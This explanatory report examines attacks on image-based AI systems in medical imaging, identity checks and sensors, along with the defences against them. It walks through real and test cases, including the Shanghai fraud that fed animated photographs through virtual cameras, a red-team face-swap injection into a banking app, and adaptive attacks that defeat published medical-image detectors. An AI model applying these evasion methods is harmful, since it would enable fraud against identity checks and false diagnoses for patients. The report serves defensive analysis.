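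| Mangaokar and colleagues | Write access to one image; no knowledge of the model | Whole image redrawn to add a disease | Classifiers and three resident physicians | Whether radiologists would accept full-resolution fakes |
| Zhou and colleagues | Write access to the image; generators trained on mammograms from the same hospital system | Signs of cancer added or removed | One model; five specialists missed many fakes | Whether the specialists' diagnoses would change |
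| RSNA, on Tordjman and colleagues | A way to submit an invented image | Wholesale replacement | Many of 17 radiologists and four AI models, in part | Whether a real patient's diagnosis would change |
| Wang and colleagues | A public image generator, with or without a real X-ray | Whole image generated | Four radiologists, about two thirds of the time for fakes based on a real X-ray | Whether diagnoses would change, or the fake would match the patient |
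| Ghosh and colleagues | Write access to the image; substitute models only | Up to 16 grey levels, in the background | Six vision-language models, to varying degrees | How many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis |
| Clusmann and colleagues | Ability to add text to the request or image | Text, sometimes hard to see | Four vision-language models | How common such errors would be, since it used images from only 18 patients |
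| Zhang and colleagues | Ability to add text to the request or video | Text, usually visible | Four vision-language models | Whether surgeons would follow the wrong advice |

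## What have real attackers done?

The researchers who altered scans in these experiments had nothing to gain from a wrong diagnosis. Criminals choose their methods for profit, so recorded crimes are better evidence of which attacks are worth the effort. But the record includes only attacks that somebody noticed and reported.

MITRE ATLAS, the US non-profit MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, labels each case an incident or an exercise. Of its first 15 cases, 11 are exercises, meaning tests or demonstrations by researchers or companies. Only one of the four incidents, a tax fraud in Shanghai, involved feeding false images to a model in use. In the other three, users of the message board 4chan taught Microsoft's chatbot Tay to post abuse, an unknown person uploaded altered ransomware to a virus-sharing site, and researchers accessed the private code of the face-recognition company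 Clearview AI through a badly configured server.

### The Shanghai tax fraud

Businesses in China issue official invoices through the tax authority, which uses them to track payments and detect evasion. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* reports that prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018. Their group registered a shell company on a government platform, which required someone to pass a face check, and used the company to issue fake invoices to clients.

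In *人脸识别破解术”成黑产业,护“脸”亟须查缺补漏*, a report for the Xinhua Daily Telegraph, Lan (2021) explains how the group passed the face check. Members bought high-definition photographs of strangers, with their identity details, for 30 yuan (about $4.60) each. An app turned each photograph into short videos in which the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth. A modified phone then supplied the video to the face check while its real camera stayed off. According to MITRE ATLAS, the phones ran a virtual camera, a program that passes stored video to other apps as if a camera had just recorded it.

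The group therefore replaced the whole recording in the data pipeline. A more accurate face matcher would not have stopped this, because the face in the video belonged to the person whose identity the group had bought. The movements were meant to prove a live person was present, but an animated photograph could show them too.

Prosecutors valued the fake invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million), which Lan says includes tax. The group itself would have earned only what its clients paid for the invoices, which was probably much less. MITRE ATLAS, however, states that the two people fraudulently collected $77 million.

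The attack was cheap. A member of the group said that they had also broken the face checks of apps for government services, payments and shopping, for 25 to 300 yuan ($4 to $46) a job. Lan found online chat groups with 100 to 300 members that offered similar services. One seller offered a modified phone for 1,650 yuan (about $250) and claimed that every app installed on it would accept an imported video. A security company told Lan that some employees paid a hacker 30 yuan a month to clock in for them.

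### Showing a fake and bypassing the camera

Local government staff in Wenzhou clocked in for absent colleagues without a hacker's help, using printed masks of the colleagues' faces, according to OECD's *Chinese Employees Bypass AI Facial Recognition Attendance System Using Printed Masks* (2025). This was a presentation attack because the staff showed a fake to a working camera, unlike the Shanghai fraud, an injection attack in which the fake never passed in front of a camera.

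Specialists separate the two kinds of attack because they leave different evidence. A camera that films a paper mask records a real object, so its pictures may show the edges of the paper, a lack of depth or the wrong kind of skin. A better camera or a guard beside it could help, and in Wenzhou surveillance cameras recorded the staff using the masks. An injection attack doesn't need a mask. Biometric Update's *Here's the newest camera hack fraudsters are using to beat facial recognition* lists what an attacker can feed in, including an old recording, a live video with the face swapped, or an entirely invented one. A better camera doesn't help if the data don't come from it, so the defender has to find out where the video came from, for example by training a model to recognise virtual cameras, as *Virtual camera detection* proposes.

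A face check that rejects masks and photographs in tests may therefore still accept injected video. Mitchell (2025), in *MITRE flags deepfake KYC threat using face-swap tools*, notes that a recent European standard, CEN 18099, covers testing whether systems resist injection attacks. "KYC" stands for "know your customer", the identity checks that banks and cryptocurrency exchanges make when someone opens an account.

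Mitchell's article is about a case that MITRE ATLAS added in November 2025. iProov, which sells face verification, has a red team, a group that attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The team attacked a mobile identity check in a test environment. Using public photographs and widely available software, it made a live face-swapped video and fed it to a financial app through a virtual camera. The app accepted a fictitious identity, and its check for a live person did not flag the video.

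MITRE ATLAS labels this case an exercise and dates it to 2024. Nobody lost money, and one successful session does not show how often the method works or how many products it would defeat. iProov also has a commercial interest in publicising the threat. Even so, the test suggests that the attack has become easier since the Shanghai fraud. The Shanghai group needed modified phones, whereas iProov's virtual camera ran on an ordinary Android phone, which a basic check for device tampering is less likely to flag.

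Criminals have used face-swapping to get past facial recognition. OECD's *AI Face-Swapping Used to Bypass Facial Recognition and Commit Financial Fraud* (2025) describes a man in Nanjing who bought the personal data of 1.95 million people, got into 23 accounts on a financial platform, and stole 15,996 yuan. He received a prison sentence of four and a half years. The OECD's incident monitor uses AI to write these summaries, so some details may be wrong. "Face-swapping" describes only how he made the fake, so he might have injected the video or held a screen up to the camera.

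Some entries labelled as incidents are weaker evidence than they appear. For example, MITRE ATLAS lists ProKYC, a tool that creates fake identity documents and matching selfie videos, as an incident. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found it on sale to criminals in 2024, and the ATLAS entry describes how a buyer could use it to open accounts. The entry is good evidence of a market for such tools, but it doesn't document a particular theft.

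Outside identity checks, the most widespread deception of sensors affects satellite navigation. A receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of faint radio signals, and a transmitter on the ground can override them with stronger counterfeits. Aircraft and ship crews have reported false positions near several conflict zones. The counterfeit signals reach every receiver in range, so the attacker doesn't have to aim at one vehicle, unlike in most attacks on cameras and LiDAR. The attacker also doesn't need to know about any AI model, because the position is wrong before a model receives it.

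### Do real attackers compute gradients?

None of these criminals needed to search for the pixel changes that would mislead a model most. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues from universities and industry argue that this is typical. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), they could not identify any real attacker who used gradients to craft an attack.

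Attackers do try to fool image models, though the paper's title is easy to misread as denying this. The paper itself describes one of the clearest recorded attempts. Phishing websites imitate a company's pages to steal passwords, and some security products detect them by comparing images, including logos. In December 2022, researchers at Norton found altered logos in the records of one such product. MITRE ATLAS, which lists the case as an incident, reports that the attackers had apparently edited the logos by hand using a few simple methods. The edits got past the model that recognises imitated brands, but other parts of the product still flagged the websites.

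The phishers had to keep each logo recognisable to victims, so Gilmer and colleagues would call their edits content-preserving. The edits did not have to stay below any size limit ε, and the attackers could make them in an ordinary image editor.

An attacker can also find faint changes without using the target's gradients. MITRE ATLAS describes a 2020 exercise in which a Microsoft red team built a system that kept altering an image and checking a model's answers until it produced errors with changes too small for a person to notice. The team practised on a publicly available version of the model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that someone attacking software that detects malicious files could also try changes at random and keep the best ones, although gradients are good at showing which changes matter. Concluding from Apruzzese and colleagues'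 title that attackers don't optimise at all would go beyond the evidence.

In a laboratory attack described in Lan's report, researchers at RealAI, a company with links to Tsinghua University, used a single photograph of a victim to make a pair of glasses with a computed pattern. Wearing the glasses, they unlocked 19 smartphone models in 15 minutes. They also passed the face checks of more than ten financial and government apps. The criminals in the same report animated photographs instead. Zhang Xudong, a product manager at RealAI, said in 2021 that most attacks on face recognition used fakes to defeat the check for a live person, but that the threat from adversarial examples was growing.

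### Eight supposedly real cases

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) looked for real attacks on machine learning, starting from the MITRE ATLAS list. They dropped cases that relied only on human effort, such as Tay, and cases with no other detailed reference, then added some well-known papers on attacks claimed to be practical. They counted an attack as real only if it occurred outside academia, against the wishes of the organisation concerned, and with malicious intent.

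They also listed six reasons for doubting that a case shows a serious risk:

- The attacker had an easier way to achieve the same goal.
- The attack would not achieve what a real attacker wants.
- Ordinary security measures would largely prevent it.
- The test used prepared academic data and ignored the rest of the system.
- Academics attacked a realistic or working system, but it isn't clear who else would want to.
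- Outsiders found the weakness and reported it to the owner, and nobody may ever have used it for harm.

At least one reason applied to seven of the eight cases.

| Case | What happened | Raff and colleagues' main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Cylance antivirus | Researchers found text that made malicious files appear harmless | They reported it to the company |
| Machine translation | Academics copied a translation model by querying it | A full copy would take over 5,000 repetitions, one for each pair of languages |
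| Clearview AI | An outsider could obtain code and data | The cause was a lapse in basic security |
| Patterned hat | A printed sticker interfered with face recognition | The sticker makes the wearer conspicuous |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to get emails past the original | Other parts of the system still worked |
| Shanghai tax fraud | Criminals passed a face check with animated photographs | A different identity check could have prevented it |
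| Bing search results | Google accused Microsoft of copying its results | None, but it had little effect on Google's business |
| Voice recognition | Academics played a computed sound to impersonate a speaker | The attack seems to need a known room and a fixed distance |

They write that the fraudsters in the Shanghai case invoiced the government, whereas the prosecutors said that the fake invoices went to clients. The difference doesn't affect their conclusion that better proof of identity would have helped more than a robust model.

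The list is small, and the criteria Raff and colleagues use make some doubts almost inevitable. Security researchers usually report a flaw before criminals are known to have used it, so a case can fail the requirement of malicious intent even if the weakness is serious. Raff and colleagues accept that this applies to Cylance. Anyone could install the product at home and study it, and Raff and colleagues consider a more robust model one of the few workable remedies.

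They also wrote in 2023 that health institutions did not yet seem to suffer from adversarial attacks, and that criminals mostly attacked them with ransomware. No malicious small-perturbation attack on a clinical system appears to be on public record. Yaben and colleagues' decoy servers recorded no attempts to alter scans either, though the servers were unlikely to attract any.

Raff and colleagues suggest that an intruder who wants to change a diagnosis would find it much easier to edit the written record than to perturb an image unnoticed. That is convincing if the intruder can reach both the record and the image. It doesn't apply to a dishonest clinician who sends photographs to an insurer's model, because editing the record wouldn't change the model's answer. Editing the record may also fail if a radiologist looks at the scan again.

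### How many systems could a stranger attack?

If few systems give attackers the access they need, we would expect few recorded attacks. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build or run AI systems what outsiders can access. About 15% worked in healthcare and 9% in the car industry or for its suppliers.

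Only 4.1% of the respondents described a system in which a third party could both submit inputs and obtain the model, as a white-box attack requires. The share rises to 34.6% if we count every system in which a third party could submit inputs, with or without access to the model. Among respondents, 36.5% allowed no queries, about 16% allowed fewer than 100, and about 16% allowed an unlimited number.

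Eight of the 11 black-box attacks compared by Grosse and colleagues needed between 100 and 1,000 queries. Only 4.8% of survey respondents set a query limit in that range, and Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers often assume more access than attackers have. But the attacks can also be used on systems that allow more queries than they need. About 24% of respondents allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, so these attacks could work against more systems than the 4.8% figure might suggest.

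Grosse and colleagues suggest that the small number of vulnerable systems may help explain why so few incidents are known. Their survey measured access, not attacks, so it can't test this directly. It also counted employees and clients as insiders, so the 4.1% and 34.6% leave out many of the people with the best opportunity to tamper with a medical scan. Respondents could report only the routes they knew about, so the real exposure may be higher. White-box access is irrelevant to attackers who want to replace the data, such as the Shanghai group, who only had to submit a video.

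### Would anyone notice?

The absence of recorded small-perturbation attacks is weak evidence that none has happened. Such attacks are hard to notice because the perturbed image looks normal and the wrong answer looks like one of the model's ordinary mistakes. The altered logos came to light in a product with several detectors, some of which still recognised the websites. A system that relied on one image model would have had no other detector to reveal the error.

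Grosse and colleagues asked respondents to estimate, on a scale from 1 to 100, how likely people would be to notice an attack. The answers centred on 50 and varied so widely that the researchers could not use them.

Even a detected attack may be hard to find in the records. The Shanghai fraud ran from 2018 but reached the newspapers only in 2021. According to Yuan (2021), the people who defeated the face checks faced punishment for infringing citizens' personal information, so a search for crimes against AI systems could miss the case. Incident databases can also fail to distinguish between attack methods. AVID's *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023) lists the same fraud under "Adversarial Example", although the group replaced the camera's video rather than perturbing it. A count of small-perturbation attacks based on that label would wrongly include this case.

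Criminal markets provide some evidence about frauds that stay hidden, because sellers still have to advertise. The sellers that Lan found offered animated faces and modified phones, and ProKYC offered fake documents and videos. These are all ways of replacing the data. This evidence is more informative about organised fraud than about a single person with access to a scan, such as a patient or a dishonest dermatologist, who might not need a market.

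Research from 2026 has not overturned Apruzzese and colleagues' argument. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, study systems that detect intruders on computer networks, and call white-box access to gradients "highly unrealistic" in practice. They assume it anyway, reasoning that a defence that survives an unusually powerful attacker should also survive a weaker one. Their reasoning depends on the weaker attacker making the same kind of change.

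Perturbation attacks may now require less expertise. An attacker once had to know how to compute a perturbation or patch, but AI agents can now write and run much of the necessary code. In 2021, Zhang Xudong worried that a free program for defeating face recognition would let criminals into many apps at once, because the industry's methods were so similar. More accessible software has also made face-swapped video easier to produce, and a criminal will compare that method with perturbations.

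Raff and colleagues expect that comparison to shift. If companies improve only their ordinary security, attacking the model will eventually be the easiest option left. In identity checks, for example, a phone that could reliably prove its video came from its own camera would stop the method used in Shanghai. A fraudster would then have to put something in front of the lens, and RealAI's glasses might become more attractive than an animated photograph.

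## Which defence answers which attacker?

Most defences protect one or two access points or resist one kind of change, so an attacker can bypass them by acting elsewhere or changing more.

### Making the model harder to mislead

On chest X-rays, Pal and colleagues compared adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked images, with smoothing the image and compressing it as a JPEG, which need less computation and are meant to remove faint noise. Smoothing and compression barely helped. Adversarial training helped much more, especially when attacked images made up a larger share of the training set. No defence brought the model's accuracy back to its level on unaltered X-rays, and the attack that redraws the image with a generator remained the hardest to resist.

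Adversarial training and certified bounds apply to the numbers that reach the model, so they don't depend on where the attacker acts. In practice, they help mainly against attackers in the data pipeline or at the model's input, because stickers, lasers and printed patches usually change the image by far more than these defences cover. They also don't help when an attacker swaps one chest X-ray for another.

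### Detectors and attackers who know about them

A detector leaves the diagnostic model unchanged and tries to recognise attacked images before anyone relies on the model's answer. It might check for unusual activity inside the network. An attacker who knows about this check can look for a change that misleads the model without causing such activity.

Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, tested five published defences against such an attacker. Two were detectors:

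- MGM learns how the network's last hidden layer normally responds, and flags images whose responses are far from the average.
- GMM does this separately for each diagnosis and also uses adversarial training.

The other three tried to make the model itself more resistant:

- The ensemble averages the answers of several networks, with adversarial training.
- The denoiser trains the network to remove noise from its input.
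- The RBF defence adds layers of radial basis functions, which respond strongly only to inputs near a learned pattern.

Levy and colleagues attacked each defence together with the model it protected. Against a detector, for example, the attacker can add the suspicion score to the quantity that projected gradient descent optimises, so that each step makes the image both more misleading and less suspicious. MGM's score made this calculation unstable, so Levy and colleagues used a simpler approximation. Images that got past the approximation also got past the real detector. All the changes stayed within the limits the defences' designers had used.

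| Defence | Images | Accuracy with no attack | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the informed attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGM | Chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Ensemble | Lung CT slices | 84.7% | 80.4% | 0% |
| Denoiser | Chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| RBF layers | Chest X-rays | 84.6% | 50% | 22.9% |
| GMM | Chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| GMM | Retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

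The RBF and GMM defences held up slightly better because their gradients were harder to compute. But the chest X-ray tests for both were yes-or-no questions, so their accuracy of about 20% was far worse than guessing. Levy and colleagues attacked the denoiser without using the protected model's parameters. They trained several substitute models with the same defence and transferred the attack from those. For the ensemble and the RBF layers, they had to use different network designs because the published ones performed poorly on their data, so those two rows test the idea behind each defence rather than the exact original system.

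Some designers of newer detectors have run this kind of test themselves. In *Learning to Verify*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network, the verifier, to check a classifier's answers on everyday photographs. The system rejects an image if the verifier assigns too low a probability to the classifier's answer. Its training included images computed to mislead both networks. With the threshold set to reject about 5% of unaltered images, 51% to 57% of successful attacks under the maximum norm still got past the verifier. An attack under the Euclidean norm got past it about 95% of the time on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, two collections of small images, but 38% of the time on STL-10, whose images are larger.

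The size limits may explain part of that difference. Changing every value in a 32-pixel-square colour image by 8 grey levels, the limit used in training, gives a Euclidean size of about 1.7. The Euclidean attack's limit was 3.0, so it could make larger changes than any the verifier had trained on. In a 96-pixel-square image, the standard size for STL-10, the same 8-level change measures 5.2, so a limit of 3.0 was comparatively strict.

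*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) proposes a detector that looks for inconsistencies between a network's layers. Against an attacker who knew both the classifier and the detector, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21% to 23%.

For medical images, Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska detect attacks by adding random noise and checking whether the model's answer changes. Across three kinds of scan and three networks, they caught 94.8% of attacked images on average and wrongly flagged 3.0% of clean ones. They write that nobody can craft an attack adapted to this method, but they don't report trying. Their attacks stopped as soon as the model's answer changed, which leaves an image close to the boundary between two answers, where a little noise can push it back. An attacker who expected the check could look for a change that survives noise, just as designers of printed patches look for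 ones that work from different angles. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska accept that their method is weaker against patches, but point out that patches are easy to see on a radiological image.

### Detectors of fabricated scans

Other detectors look for traces of an image generator. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes one that was 99.2% accurate on the kinds of images it was designed for. Under conditions meant to resemble deployment, it recognised 99% of fakes but rejected 40% of authentic scans. At those rates, if one scan in 1,000 were fake, a hospital would reject about 400 genuine scans for each fake it caught. The detector's accuracy was 77% on images from an unfamiliar family of generators and 59% on images distorted by resizing, printing or recompression.

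Chen and Feng then let the detector improve without retraining. It examined its mistakes on batches of 40 labelled images, then wrote notes and small image-analysis programs for later use. The system kept only the changes that passed a test on separate images. In the best version, accuracy rose from 76.5% to 87.9% on undistorted images and from 59.0% to 70.5% on distorted ones. The method needs someone to label which images are fake, so a hospital can't use it to learn from forgeries that nobody has noticed.

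*HexMIL* (2026) trains a detector on CT scans altered by one generator and tests it on scans altered by other, unfamiliar generators. It reports that general-purpose object detectors had performed poorly on altered CT scans because they were not trained on medical data.

An attacker can also add a small perturbation to a fabricated scan so that the detector accepts it. *RAID* (2025) tested seven detectors of AI-generated images against small perturbations and found that they were generally not robust, even those that did well on unperturbed images. A perturbation computed for one detector often worked on others of similar design. But each such attack had a success rate of 7.5% or less against at least one other detector. Using several very different detectors might therefore stop an attacker who knows only one of them. Levy and colleagues' success against the ensemble suggests that this defence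 would help less against an attacker who knows them all.

### Signing an image at capture

Levy and colleagues recommend that hospitals rely on stronger network security and digital signatures instead. Levy, Amit and Mirsky (2026), in *The Security of Deep Learning Defenses in Medical Imaging*, give the same advice in an extended version of the study. A signature doesn't depend on how an altered image looks or how a model responds to it. It works as follows:

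1. The scanner holds a private key, a secret number that should never leave the machine. Anyone may have the matching public key.
2. After making an image, the scanner computes a hash of the pixels and of details such as the patient's name and the date.
3. The scanner encrypts the hash with the private key. The result is the signature, which it stores in the file.
4. The recipient computes the hash of the file it has received.
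5. The recipient decrypts the signature with the public key and compares the two hashes. If they match, nobody has changed the signed data.

If anyone changes even one pixel, the comparison fails. An attacker can compute the new hash but can't make a valid signature for it without the private key. An unsigned hash offers less protection, because someone who can rewrite a file on the PACS may also be able to rewrite a hash stored beside it. The hospital would have to keep unsigned hashes somewhere the attacker couldn't reach.

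A signature exposes a small perturbation, a fabricated tumour and a replaced pixel array equally well, but only if the attacker made the change after signing. Finlayson and colleagues describe an ophthalmologist who fixes an adversarial patch to the lens of a retinal camera so that another company's model classifies every patient as diseased. The camera's signatures on those photographs would still be valid. *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* describes a similar risk for microscope images, in which someone tampers with the slide holder or coverslip before the scanner photographs the tissue.

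A signature also doesn't help if the wrong person lies in the scanner, or if a dishonest operator enters the wrong name. An intruder who controls the scanner can have it sign anything. If the scanner signs only the finished picture, someone can alter the raw measurements before reconstruction and still get a valid signature.

An old signature also remains valid, so a patient could reuse an old healthy film unless the recipient checked the signed date and examination number against the current request. The recipient cannot tell from a signature whether the patient had several scans and submitted only the most favourable one.

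Signatures also leave a gap at the receiving end. Software usually rescales an image before the model reads it, and the rescaled copy no longer matches the signature, so the check misses an attacker who can alter the data after it. Levy and colleagues recommend checking signatures at the endpoints, such as radiologists' workstations and AI tools, just before analysis.

### Why hospitals rarely use DICOM signatures

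The DICOM standard has a field for digital signatures, and some scanners can create these signatures. Levy and colleagues argue that hospitals are well placed to use this field because the PACS can track an image from creation to analysis. By contrast, a company that checks uploaded photographs usually has no control over the camera.

But the standard doesn't require scanners to add signatures, other systems to preserve them or recipients to check them. Hospitals also have legitimate reasons to change files, such as correcting a misspelt name, removing details that identify a patient for research or compressing an image. A signature that covers the changed data then fails verification, and staff have to work out whether the change was legitimate.

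Finlayson and colleagues argue that any hospital-wide system of this kind would be slow to spread. In 2018, five companies supplied about half the US market for electronic health records and hundreds of others supplied the rest, with no shared way to verify that a message was intact. They also cite estimates that upgrading to a newer set of diagnostic codes cost large health centres up to $20 million each and took up to 15 years.

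Signing images gives limited protection when only some scanners do it. If half of a hospital's scanners can't sign, its image archive (PACS) has to accept unsigned files, so an attacker can alter a signed scan and remove the signature. To prevent this, the hospital needs a list of the machines that always sign, and has to reject any unsigned file labelled as coming from one of them.

Two simpler measures provide part of the same protection. Encrypted connections and proper passwords keep many outsiders away from the files, though they don't stop an authorised employee. A hospital that sends separate copies to the PACS and the AI server could also compare the hashes of the two copies. This would reveal an attack that changed only one copy, but not one that happened before the copies were made.

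Neither measure stops a clinician who edits an image before sending it to an insurer. For that case, Finlayson and colleagues suggest sending raw images to an independent organisation for processing and analysis, so that neither the clinic nor the insurer can alter them.

### Signed photographs

Some camera makers sign ordinary photographs under a standard called C2PA, developed by a group of technology and media companies. The signed record can also list later edits, so an editor can crop a picture without losing all evidence of its origin.

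In September 2025, Nikon suspended the signing service for its Z6III camera after a photographer found a fault in it. The camera's multiple-exposure mode could combine a new exposure with an existing picture and sign the result, even if the existing picture came from a camera without the signing function. Nikon later revoked the certificates it had issued. The fault was in the camera's software, which signed pixels that didn't come from its own sensor, rather than in the cryptography.

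A camera can also correctly sign a misleading photograph. Anyone can display a fabricated picture on a good screen and photograph it, and the signature will be valid because the camera recorded that light. Sony's system stores depth information with the picture, which can show that the camera was pointed at a flat surface. This helps detect a photographed screen, but not a staged scene with real objects.

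An attacker might also insert hardware between the image sensor and the processor that signs its output. Defending against this requires evidence from the sensor itself. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues mention earlier research that encrypted an image sensor's signal using tiny physical differences between the sensor's light-sensitive transistors, which lets a recipient verify where the signal came from.

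### Filters, extra sensors and challenges

When an attacker aims sound, light or radio waves at a sensor, the reading is false before any device can sign it. Manufacturers can shield the sensor or filter out signals it isn't meant to measure. For example, a filter can remove ultrasound before it reaches a microphone's amplifier, which might otherwise turn it into an audible command. Barua and Al Faruque (2022), in *Sensor Security*, reviewed the defences proposed for 15 published sensor attacks. They concluded that none could contain a false signal at the same frequency as the true one, because a filter that removes one also removes the other. They also found no defence that could recover information from a saturated sensor, such as a camera blinded by a laser.

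Random sampling times help against aliasing, in which regular sampling turns a fast wave into a slow, believable signal. If the converter samples at irregular times, the same wave produces scattered values that look like noise. But this doesn't help against a constant false signal, which has the same value whenever the converter samples it.

Another approach is to add a dummy sensor, whose circuit picks up the same interference as the real one but doesn't respond to the quantity being measured. A dummy thermometer, for example, wouldn't respond to the temperature of the room, so a sudden signal from it would mean that something was interfering with the circuit.

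Extra working sensors can also expose an attack if the attacker controls fewer than half of them and the system gives them suitable weights. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues describe an attack on a driving system that combined satellite navigation, LiDAR and motion sensors. When the LiDAR and motion readings happened to be very uncertain, the system relied mainly on satellite navigation, so false satellite signals could take over the combined estimate. Extra sensors also add cost. A second set of motion sensors on a drone, for example, requires a new circuit layout and changes to the flight software. Xiao, Zhu and colleagues suggest a cheaper accelerometer design in which one device has several moving parts that resonate at different frequencies, so a single tone would be unlikely to disturb them all.

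A system can also test whether a sensor's readings are live. PyCRA, a method published in 2015, does this for active sensors, which send out energy and measure what comes back. The sensor stops transmitting at random moments. If it still receives a signal during the silence, that signal must come from somewhere else. PyCRA doesn't work for passive sensors, such as cameras and ordinary thermometers, because they transmit nothing. Researchers also bypassed it in 2016 with a low-cost circuit. PyCRA fails if the attacker's electronics are fast enough to detect the silence and stop transmitting before the sensor checks.

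Face checks use a similar idea when they ask a person to nod or blink, but the animated photographs in Shanghai could do both. A less predictable challenge is to flash random colours on the phone's screen and look for their reflection on the skin. An old recording wouldn't show the right colours, but software that generates a fake face live might be able to add them.

### Earlier images and human reviewers

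Comparing a new scan with the patient's earlier ones defends only against replacement with another person's image, whether that person was scanned in the patient's place or someone swapped the file afterwards.

Human reviewers are more useful against small perturbations, where a disagreement between the radiologist and the model may be a warning sign. Pal and colleagues suggest that tests of medical AI should look for such disagreements when the visible clinical content hasn't changed. But this works only if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the model's answer, or at least doesn't defer to it.

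Software might detect a convincing false tumour better than a human reviewer. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (2025) reports that its detector outperformed human experts on several types of medical image. Its dataset covers six types of image and twelve generators, so it doesn't show how well the detector or the experts would do on images from a new generator.

Reviewers can also watch the sensor and its surroundings. A guard can see a paper mask in front of a camera, and a technician can notice a sticker on a lens. This doesn't help when the attacker is the person responsible for checking.

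### Checking where a face video came from

In identity checks, the attacker often owns the camera. A hospital can choose its scanners and control their keys, but a bank has to accept video from phones that its customers may have modified.

NIST's 2025 digital identity guidelines, SP 800-63-4, treat this as a separate problem from recognising masks. They require services that check identity remotely to use technical controls that increase confidence that a genuine sensor produced the images during the check, and to examine the images for signs of manipulation. A service might look for virtual cameras, phones with their built-in restrictions removed, and software that imitates a phone on an ordinary computer.

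The European technical specification CEN/TS 18099 sets out how to test such controls. It separates the method of injection, such as a virtual camera, from the material injected, such as a face-swapped video. A laboratory has to test different combinations of the two, because a system might block a common virtual camera but accept the same video through modified hardware, or detect crude face swaps but miss better ones.

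These checks can become outdated as attackers change their methods, and many rely on information from a phone that the attacker controls. A key stored in a separate security chip can give stronger evidence that the phone's software is unmodified. Even then, an attacker could hold a screen in front of the real camera, so a service also needs controls against presentation attacks.

### Defences and access points

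In the table, "full" means a correctly installed defence would expose every change of the kinds listed at that access point. "Partial" means the defence works only for some changes, attackers or designs. The marks refer to the attacks typical of each access point. For example, adversarial training gets "none" for the scene because a sticker on a road sign is usually far larger than the changes used in training.

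| Defence | Scene | Sensor | Data pipeline | Model's input | Changes covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | None | Partial | Partial | Small perturbations like those used in training |
| Certified bound | None | None | Partial | Partial | Small perturbations below the proved limit |
| Detector of perturbations | None | None | Partial | Partial | Small perturbations, mainly by attackers who don't know about it |
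| Detector of fabricated images | None | None | Partial | Partial | Fabricated findings and invented images, mainly from familiar generators |
| Signature at capture | None | None | Full after signing, none before | Partial: only until the last check | All three kinds; old scans only if the recipient checks the date |
| Encryption and access control | None | None | Partial | Partial | All three kinds, by outsiders |
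| Shielding and filtering | None | Partial | None | None | Injected signals outside the sensor's normal range |
| Several different sensors | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | False data that affect fewer than half of the sensors |
| Active challenge | Partial | Partial | Partial | None | Recordings and signals that can't respond in time |
| Comparison with earlier images | Partial | None | Partial | Partial | Replacement with another person's image |
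| Human review | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Small perturbations, and anything visibly wrong |
| Checks for injected video | None | None | Partial | None | Replaced video, by known methods |

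## How should the threat model shape a risk assessment?

A hospital or carmaker can't pay for every defence, and a robust model, the defence researchers have studied most, doesn't stop an attacker who replaces the sensor data. A risk assessment should therefore start with the attackers before choosing defences. Evtimov and colleagues recommend judging defences by the "work factor", the effort an attack demands. A good defence makes an attack take a lot of effort without being hard to install.

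An assessment along these lines has six steps:

1. List the people who would gain from a wrong answer, and which wrong answer each of them wants.
2. Write down which access points each can reach, what they can change there, and how many attempts they get.
3. Find the cheapest way each could succeed, including ways that don't involve the model.
4. Ask who would notice, and whether they would notice in time to undo the result.
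5. Estimate how serious the harm would be, how many people it would affect and how long it could continue.
6. For each proposed defence, repeat step 3 as if the defence were already in place. If the next cheapest route costs the attacker little more, the defence has achieved little.

The third step needs people who understand the whole system. In the products that Evtimov and colleagues examined, weaknesses often came from the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and more accurate models would not have fixed them. If one model fails to reject an invalid input, the next model receives data it was not designed to handle. At Phu Tho, for example, the main classifier relied on a smaller network to check that each image showed a chest.

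### A triage tool and three attackers

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to sort 100,000 chest X-rays a year into urgent and routine. Radiologists read urgent films within an hour and routine ones the next day. The hospital also reads films for an outside clinic, and an insurer pays that clinic for a follow-up CT scan as soon as the tool marks a film urgent. Suppose also that the hospital faces three attackers, each with a motive that researchers have described.

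The clinic wants urgent results for healthy patients so that it can bill for more CT scans. It takes the films itself, can send as many as it likes and sees every result, but it doesn't have the model's parameters. Its easiest method is to bill for CT scans it never performed, because that doesn't require misleading a model. Chang and colleagues mention this kind of fraud, known as phantom billing. They also cite a recent US healthcare fraud case with 193 defendants, including 76 doctors and other medical professionals, and $1.6 billion in losses.

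If the insurer asks for an urgent result with every bill, the clinic can send a sick patient's film under a healthy patient's name. Making small changes to the healthy patient's own film would take more skill and be easier to notice, because the radiologist would see clear lungs within the hour and might eventually realise that one clinic was sending an unusual number of false alarms. With a sick patient's film, the radiologist would agree with the tool, so the hospital would have no error to investigate. The insurer would lose money, the healthy patient would have a false diagnosis on record, and other urgent patients would wait longer.

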